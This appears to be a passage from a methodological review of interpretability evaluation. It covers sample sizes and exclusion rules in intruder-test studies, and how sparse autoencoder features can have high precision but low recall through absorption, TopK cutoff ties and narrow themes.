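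### How three studies chose their numbers

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 user studies of explanations for AI systems, published between 2012 and mid-2022, and found that most did not justify their sample sizes. The review covers explainable AI in general, so we can't tell from it whether studies using intruder tests are better or worse than average. Hoyle and colleagues surveyed 40 topic-modelling papers and found only 11 that included multiple model runs or significance tests.

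Zimmermann and colleagues ran a pilot to decide how many units to test in their comparison of nine image networks. The first authors and other lab members did the prediction task for two networks, whose average scores differed by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The team decided that a 10-point difference was large enough to matter in practice. They calculated that 86 units per network would give 95% power to detect it at a significance level of 1%, which allowed for five tests on the same data.

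They chose 30 answers per unit so that each unit's score would have a standard error of no more than about 10 points. A participant could do 40 real trials without getting too tired, so 86 units would have required 64.5 participants. They cut the number of units to 84, which requires exactly 63. They showed each set of images to three people, so the 30 answers for a unit are not fully independent, because a confusing set is likely to mislead all three.

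The team planned carefully, but for a 10-point difference. Under the same assumptions, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The team also compared all 36 pairs of networks instead of making five comparisons. They used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest *p*-value with the significance level divided by 36, the next smallest with the level divided by 35, and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its threshold. This limits false alarms but reduces power further. Their mostly non-significant results are therefore good evidence against large differences between the networks, but weak evidence against differences of a few points.

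Planning for 5 points would have taken four times as many units, about 344 per network. At 30 answers per unit, that means 258 participants. The team paid $2.79 per session, so each network would have cost about $720 before platform fees and replacements for excluded workers. They estimated roughly $25,000 for scoring every unit in GoogLeNet, so a study that can't afford to score every unit can still afford a precise average for a network.

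Hoyle and colleagues used a simulation to choose the number of raters for their intruder test of topics. They assumed that raters find the intruder 85% of the time for a coherent topic and one time in six for an incoherent one. They then simulated two models with fifty topics each, one of which had four fewer coherent topics than the other, a difference in average accuracy of about 5.5 percentage points. They needed 25 raters per topic to detect this difference with 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

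The main text of their paper instead gives a minimum of 15 raters for both the intruder and rating tasks. The published intruder scores for single topics, such as 23%, 65% and 77%, are consistent with 26 answers per topic, so the study seems to have used the larger number. Hoyle and colleagues also criticise Chang and colleagues' original study for using only eight raters. Under the simulation's assumptions, eight raters would detect the difference about 45% of the time.

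But the simulation only covers uncertainty about the raters. It holds the two sets of topics fixed and tests whether raters can tell which is better. If each topic has an even chance of being coherent, two runs of the same method will typically differ by about five coherent topics (the standard deviation is √(2 × 50 × 0.25)), more than the four in the simulation. Twenty-five raters could therefore correctly find that one run produced better topics than another even though both used the same method, so showing that one method is better requires several runs of each.

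Hoyle and colleagues also considered how to show that two models are about equally good. A non-significant difference isn't enough, since a small study can produce one even when the models differ. The usual approach is to choose a margin and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. For intruder scores, they set the margin at 5 points and needed to rule out a difference in only one direction.

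Colin and colleagues ran a pilot to decide whether to test more features or test each one more often. They collected answers on 80 neurons from the image network DINOv2, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from those answers to see how much the network's average score varied.

| Data kept | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all answers | 2.9 points |
| 30 neurons, all answers | 1.4 points |
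| 60 neurons, all answers | 0.6 points |
| 80 neurons, one image and one trial each | 3.8 points |
| 80 neurons, one image and three trials each | 2.8 points |
| 80 neurons, ten images and one trial each | 0.8 points |

They concluded that the number of features matters more, and in the main experiment they tested hundreds of features per network with few repetitions. The conclusion is right, but the table makes the estimate from 60 neurons look more precise than it is. Any 60 neurons drawn from a pool of 80 include three quarters of the pool, so their average must be close to the pool's. The figures are consistent with a standard deviation of about 10 points across neurons' scores. For 60 neurons drawn from a large network, the standard error would then be about 1.3 points, not 0.6. The last three rows leave out this source of error, because every sample contains the same 80 neurons. Including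 it would add about 1.1 points of uncertainty to each row (combined as the square root of the sum of squares), which strengthens the case for testing more features.

### Excluding raters and fixing the analysis in advance

A planned sample size refers to usable answers, so the researcher has to recruit extra people. Zimmermann and colleagues kept 57% of the answers they collected, even though they admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. At that rate, a study would need about 110 recruits to get 63 usable participants. Colin and colleagues kept 86% of their participants, a rate that would require about 74 recruits. Fel and colleagues prepared a filter based on response times, but it removed nobody.

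Good exclusion rules use evidence of attention that is separate from the result. Colin and colleagues required at least four correct answers in six practice trials, correct answers on all four catch trials, and a completion time within three standard deviations of the average. Zimmermann and colleagues also excluded anyone who spent under 15 seconds on the instructions or took more than 2,500 seconds overall. Hoyle and colleagues mixed 16 deliberately bad topics into their rating task, which helped them spot people who weren't reading the words.

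Excluding people for low scores on the real trials is much riskier. Suppose everyone guesses on 20 two-option trials, and the researcher drops anyone who scores below 55%. The people who remain will average 61%. The 55% cut-off that Dreyer and colleagues used probably raised their participants' average in the same way, though that average, 85.6%, is far too high to come from guessing.

The researcher should also choose the rules before seeing the results, to avoid trying several reasonable rules and keeping the one that makes the new method look best. Preregistration guards against this by putting a dated plan on a public record before data collection starts. The plan should state the number of concepts and raters, the exclusion rules, the main comparison and the statistical model. Colin and colleagues describe their quality checks as pre-specified, which is good practice, but readers can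 verify this only if the plan is public. Recruiting until 63 people pass, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, is also safe, because the stopping point doesn't depend on which network is scoring higher.

Some choices can only be made after looking at the data, and a study can say so. Jedryszek and Crook say that they thought of ranking features by how consistently they fire on a single amino acid after seeing that this predicted the judge's accuracy on the same 141 features. They call the comparison exploratory and recommend repeating it on a different set of features.

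## Features that fit their examples but miss other cases

Running more trials reduces the random error in an intruder score, but even thousands of trials provide almost no information about a feature's recall. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 of every 1,000 texts, and a feature fires on a fifth of those texts and on nothing else. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is only 20%. Raters could still find nearly every intruder and conclude that the feature detects the concept.

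### Why missed cases hardly affect the score

Suppose a concept occurs in 1,000 of a million texts, and a feature fires on 200 of those 1,000 and on no other texts. The designer draws every exemplar from the 200, so all the exemplars are true instances. The 800 missed instances can enter a trial only as the intruder. The intruder is drawn at random from the 999,800 texts where the feature doesn't fire, so it is a missed instance in about 0.08% of trials.

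In such a trial, all five texts contain the concept, so the rater has to guess. A rater who otherwise makes no mistakes would score 99.94% on this feature, compared with 100% on a feature with perfect recall. A study with 50 trials per feature would have a 4% chance of including at least one of these trials.

More generally, let *π* be the share of texts that contain the concept and *r* the feature's recall. If precision is 100%, the share of silent texts that contain the concept is

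*q* = *π*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *πr*)

and a perfect rater facing *m* options scores 1 − *q*(1 − 1/*m*). As recall falls towards zero, *q* rises only as far as *π*. With five options, low recall can therefore cost at most 0.08 percentage points for a concept found in 1 of 1,000 texts, and 8 points for one found in a tenth of all texts.

Tests based on descriptions can have the same weakness. Paulo and colleagues intended detection to measure both the precision and the recall of a description. But if the scoring model is given 100 randomly chosen passages where the feature is inactive, there is only about an 8% chance that any of them contains this concept.

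Intruders that resemble the concept would change the result. Suppose the designer uses an embedding model to find the 1,000 silent texts most similar to the exemplars, and 600 of them are missed instances. A perfect rater would find the intruder in 40% of trials and guess in the other 60%, for a score of 52%. The same rater would score 100% on a feature with full recall. But as with any matched distractor, a low score could also mean that raters can't tell where the feature's boundary is, so measuring recall directly is better.

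### New texts that resemble the exemplars

Measuring recall directly requires a set of instances of a concept chosen without regard to when the feature fires. No such set exists for a concept without a name, so *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write one.

For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short snippets from two million tokens of text: the ten that activated it most, and five more sampled with a bias towards strong activations. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the snippets, with the activating tokens marked, and instructed it to write ten similar texts that varied only in the ways the examples did. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", one of the new texts is about a watermelon-eating contest at a birthday party. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires.

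The model never received a description of the feature. When Tian and colleagues added descriptions, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

The study sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and kept 2,061 after filtering. Most of these had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features with description-based scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, and 23 (just under 2%) had a sensitivity of at most 0.2. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between sensitivity and description-based score was only 0.24.

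Ten texts are too few to measure one feature precisely. A feature that fires on 70% of such texts will fire on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 are probably better than their results suggest. It would fire on two or fewer less than 0.2% of the time, so luck is a much weaker explanation for the 23. Eight of the 23 never fired at all. For three of them, the new texts may be at fault, because they opened with the words that should have activated the feature and so gave the network no earlier context.

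GPT-4.1-mini might also have written poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with the exemplars of highly rated features, without knowing where each text had come from:

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New texts on which the feature stayed silent | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the exemplars |
| True exemplars | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| New texts written for another feature | 16 | All "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

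With so few true exemplars, the 95% interval for the four-point difference runs from about −14 to 22 points, so the imitations could be noticeably worse than the true exemplars. Still, the feature didn't fire on 62 of the texts, which made them the most likely to be faulty, and the annotators called only one of them unrelated.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Adjusting for how often features fire didn't remove the decline. Tian and colleagues found a similar but much weaker trend in seven types of SAE from SAEBench, a public benchmark, where the averages stayed close to 0.98 at every dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 features.

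All of these figures depend on heavy filtering. A feature had to fire at least 15 times in the two million tokens, and at least 90% of its shortened snippets had to activate it when the network processed them on their own. The second rule removed 51% of the features tested in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones. On the SAEBench dictionaries, it raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

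The rule is sensible because a feature that needs a long context can't fire on a short imitation, and that isn't a failure of recall. But a feature that often fails to fire on its own shortened exemplars may also be unreliable, so the averages after filtering probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. The averages also don't cover the rarest features, which the first rule excluded.

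### When a specific feature replaces a general one

Training can cause a feature to miss some inputs that fit its concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe how a general feature can fail to activate on an input because a more specific feature already supplies the same information. They call this feature absorption.

"A is for Absorption" studied the first letters of words, which a program can label perfectly. In one SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most of these words but not on "short". Feature 1085 fires on "short" instead, and also on "SHORT" and other variants.

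The penalty on activations explains why training produces this arrangement. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as a direction **s** and the word "short" as a direction **t**, where the two are perpendicular and each has length 1. The word "short" then produces the activation **s** + **t**. An SAE with one feature for each direction must activate both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2.

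A solution with a lower penalty gives the second feature the combined direction **s** + **t**. The first feature's encoder then subtracts **t** from **s**, so that its activation on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0. Only the second feature fires, the reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty is 1. On other S words, the first feature fires as before.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Let δ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. If *p*₁₁ is the probability that both patterns occur and *p*₁₀ the probability that only the general one does, the expected penalty is

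*p*₁₁(2 − δ) + *p*₁₀

This falls steadily as δ rises, while the reconstruction error stays at zero, so training favours full absorption.

They also trained an SAE on artificial data in which a general pattern occurred in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%. When the two patterns occurred independently, the SAE recovered both. When the specific pattern occurred only alongside the general one, the general feature did not activate on any input that contained both, so it had perfect precision but 80% recall (0.20/0.25). When the strength of the general pattern varied, its feature sometimes activated weakly on these inputs instead of not at all, so some partly absorbed cases will appear among a feature's weak activations.

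For the real network, Chanin and colleagues checked that feature 1085 supplies the information that feature 6510 leaves out. Setting 1085 to zero on "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other feature to zero did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of 1085's direction that points towards "starts with S".

An intruder test would probably not reveal any of this. Raters who noticed the shared initial would do well on feature 6510, and feature 1085 would be even easier because every exemplar would have some form of "short" in bold.

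Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if none of the main features for the letter activates and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest.

Absorption and recall measure different things. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main feature covers seven of ten words starting with S and other features cover the remaining three. Recall is 70% and absorption is 30%. If other features covered only two of those three words, recall would still be 70%, but absorption would be 20% and the dictionary would have lost some of the information altogether.

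A feature can also fail to fire because of what else the input contains. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports a test on artificial data that compares the features firing on a combination of two patterns with those firing on each pattern alone. Precision stayed close to 1, but recall was lower because some of the expected features didn't fire on the combination. The effect was mild, with most scores between 0.8 and 1.

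### A crowded cutoff in TopK SAEs

Features compete explicitly in a TopK SAE, which keeps only the *K* largest activations on each input. If *K* is 128, the feature ranked 128th is kept, but it is set to zero if a small change of wording pushes it to 129th.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. GPT-4o paraphrased a set of texts, and the researchers checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning. They calculated how often a feature that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of *K*, training each of the nine combinations three times. The table shows the results for rare features, which they define as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

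| *K* | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a near tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

A near tie means the scores in places *K* and *K* + 1 differ by less than 0.01. Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as *K* rose, so a researcher who chose *K* by reconstruction alone would pick the setting with the least reliable rare features.

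The features closest to the cutoff were the most likely to drop out after paraphrasing. Of the eighth of features with the smallest margins, 94% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the eighth with the largest margins.

The decline can occur even if features don't miss more instances when *K* is larger. Sensitivity counts only cases in which the feature fired on the original text. Raising *K* from 32 to 128 adds many weaker activations, which a smaller *K* would have excluded from both the original and the paraphrase. These borderline cases lower the average, even if the feature is just as reliable on the texts that activate it strongly.

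Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend. In their study, SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. The two studies differ in several ways that might explain this:

- Tian and colleagues' new texts could repeat the word that activates a feature, while a paraphrase often replaces it. One of Huang and colleagues' pairs changes "favorite color" to "most cherished color". If a feature responds to the word "favorite", it should go silent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some features may encode wording in this way.
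- Huang and colleagues averaged the network's activations over all the tokens in a text before running the SAE, so a feature that responds to one word has to stand out against everything else in the text.
- Their "rare" features are fairly common by the standards of large SAEs. In the largest dictionary, roughly 8,800 of the 11,900 features that ever fired were rarer still, and the averages leave them out.

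Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. They added a training penalty for features that are active on the original text but, on its paraphrase, don't score clearly above the features just below the cutoff. On 1,712 new pairs, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The gain was only 1.7 points on a Qwen model, and sensitivity fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B. The penalty may help only when many features score close to the cutoff, since far fewer did in Gemma than in the other two models.

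### Scoring features against human labels

A researcher can calculate recall without writing new inputs if people have already labelled the concept in a large collection. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for SAEs trained on the image networks CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

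The feature matched to each label was the one with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A feature with 100% precision and 20% recall is the kind that passes an intruder test, but its F1 score is only 0.33 (2 × 1 × 0.2/1.2).

One concept may be split across several features, so Klotz and colleagues also matched each label to a group of features. Their program picks the feature that best fits the label, sets aside the images it covers, and picks the one that best fits the rest. It stops after three features, or earlier if another wouldn't raise the F1 score. The group counts as firing when any member fires. If three features each covered a different fifth of a concept with no false positives, the group would have a recall of 60% and an F1 score of 0.75.

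Groups matched the labels better than single features did in every type of SAE. When the program could use up to 20 features in one SAE, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. But the groups still matched the labels much less well than simple classifiers that Klotz and colleagues trained on the same activations and labels. The networks' activations therefore contained information about these concepts that the matched features missed.

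A large dictionary will match some labels by luck. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

They also tested whether the matched features respond to the concept itself or to something that tends to accompany it. An image generator edited photographs to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object. After checking, 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. The score is

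Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

where each Δ is the average change in whether the matched group fires. Suppose the group for "spotted breast" switches on in 40% of the pairs that add spots, and the group for the pattern they replace switches off in 30%. If nothing changes in the other pairs, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to about 2,000 features, but their response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Some of the apparent improvement must therefore have come from other things in the photographs. Klotz and colleagues show a feature matched to "sports ball" whose four strongest images are all tennis scenes, one with no visible ball.

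This method works only for concepts that somebody has labelled. Artificial data avoid labelling mistakes but have the same limitation. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, generates activations from 16,384 known patterns and calculates each SAE feature's precision and recall for the pattern it matches best. Those patterns are random directions, so the benchmark can measure how well an SAE recovers them, but not which concepts a language model has learned.

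### Does the feature track a narrower concept?

A feature may appear to have low recall because the researcher inferred too broad a concept from its exemplars and measured recall against that concept. For example, a feature that seems to detect units of measurement but misses 80% of them may instead detect metric units in recipes and miss none of those.

A feature that misses many examples of a concept can still have a clear theme. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. Each would have poor recall for "starts with L", but together they cover the letter. The label can also be too narrow. In Klotz and colleagues' study, three of the four strongest images for "orange upperparts" lacked the label because the orange was on the birds' undersides. The matched features seem to track orange plumage in general.

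Tian and colleagues designed their test with this objection in mind. GPT-4.1-mini imitates the exemplars instead of working from a description, so its texts shouldn't cover a broader concept. If all 15 snippets come from recipes, the new texts should be recipes too. However, 15 snippets may not be enough to show where the boundary lies. If only two of them mention a non-metric unit, the model may reasonably include ounces, and annotators who see a few of the snippets may reasonably accept the result. The blinded check shows only that people couldn't see a difference between the silent texts and the exemplars, so a difference may still have existed.

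Even if the narrower concept is real, people who inferred the broader one from the exemplars will wrongly expect the feature to fire on new cases that fit only the broader concept. The reply therefore doesn't justify the researcher's understanding of the feature.

The reply that a feature represents a narrower concept can also explain away too much. Feature 6510 has excellent recall if its concept is defined as "starts with S, except for *short* and the other words it misses", and a list of exceptions like this could excuse any gap. The reply is only interesting if someone can state the narrower concept's boundary without listing the cases one by one.

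A researcher could test this by writing a narrower rule from some of the hits and misses, then using it to predict the feature's response to new instances. If "metric units only" correctly predicts that the feature will fire on litres but not on pints, the narrower concept is a good explanation. Edited pairs make the test more precise. Changing "200 grams" to "seven ounces" should switch the feature off, while changing the cook's name should not.

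Successful predictions still don't rule out absorption, because a rule can describe an absorbed case perfectly well. For that, the researcher has to look at the other features and at the network's output, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short". In a TopK SAE, it also helps to look at the score that the feature received before the cutoff. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Which cases the feature misses | Information about the broad concept | Score before the cutoff |
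|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower concept | Those outside a boundary that people can state | Other features may cover the remaining cases | Usually well below |
| Absorption | Those with a specific feature of their own | The specific feature supplies it, and the network uses it | Usually well below |
| Crowded cutoff | Those that lose a close contest, so harmless rewording can change the result | Partly missing from the features that fire | Just below |

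A narrower theme can be hard to distinguish from absorption. If one feature covers metric units and another covers imperial units, with little overlap or omission, most people would say that each has a narrower theme. If a general feature covers every unit except "furlong" and "fathom", which have their own features, absorption is the better description. In cases between these, the choice depends on how many exceptions a person is willing to remember.

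### When missed cases matter

Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to detect harmful requests. Suppose a company uses it to monitor a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With 100% precision and 20% recall, the feature flags 200 requests, all of them harmful, and misses the other 800. Reviewers who check the flagged requests see no mistakes, and an excellent intruder score would only make them more confident in the feature.

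Low recall is therefore a serious fault whenever someone treats a feature's failure to activate as evidence that the concept is absent. The monitor's designers need a labelled set of harmful requests that they found without using the feature, preferably covering many phrasings and kinds of harm. They can also use this set to train an ordinary classifier on the network's activations, and the classifier will often work better than a single feature. No feature in Chanin and colleagues' study matched such a classifier at recognising first letters.

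Combining features helps, but the combination may still do worse than a simple classifier. On a small set of photographs, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an F1 score of about 0.998 for a simple classifier, compared with 0.897 and 0.752 for the best combinations of features from two types of SAE. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because the two methods didn't make equal use of the labels.

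Low recall matters much less to someone who uses features to generate hypotheses. A researcher reading customer complaints might notice a feature that fires on 200 messages about late refunds. Those messages are enough to suggest that late refunds are a problem, even if the feature misses another 800 like them. The researcher can then search for the rest by other means.

Counting the complaints with this feature would make them look five times rarer than they are. It could also distort a comparison between two groups of customers. If the feature fires on "refund" but not on "money back", a difference in its firing rate may reflect only the words that each group prefers.
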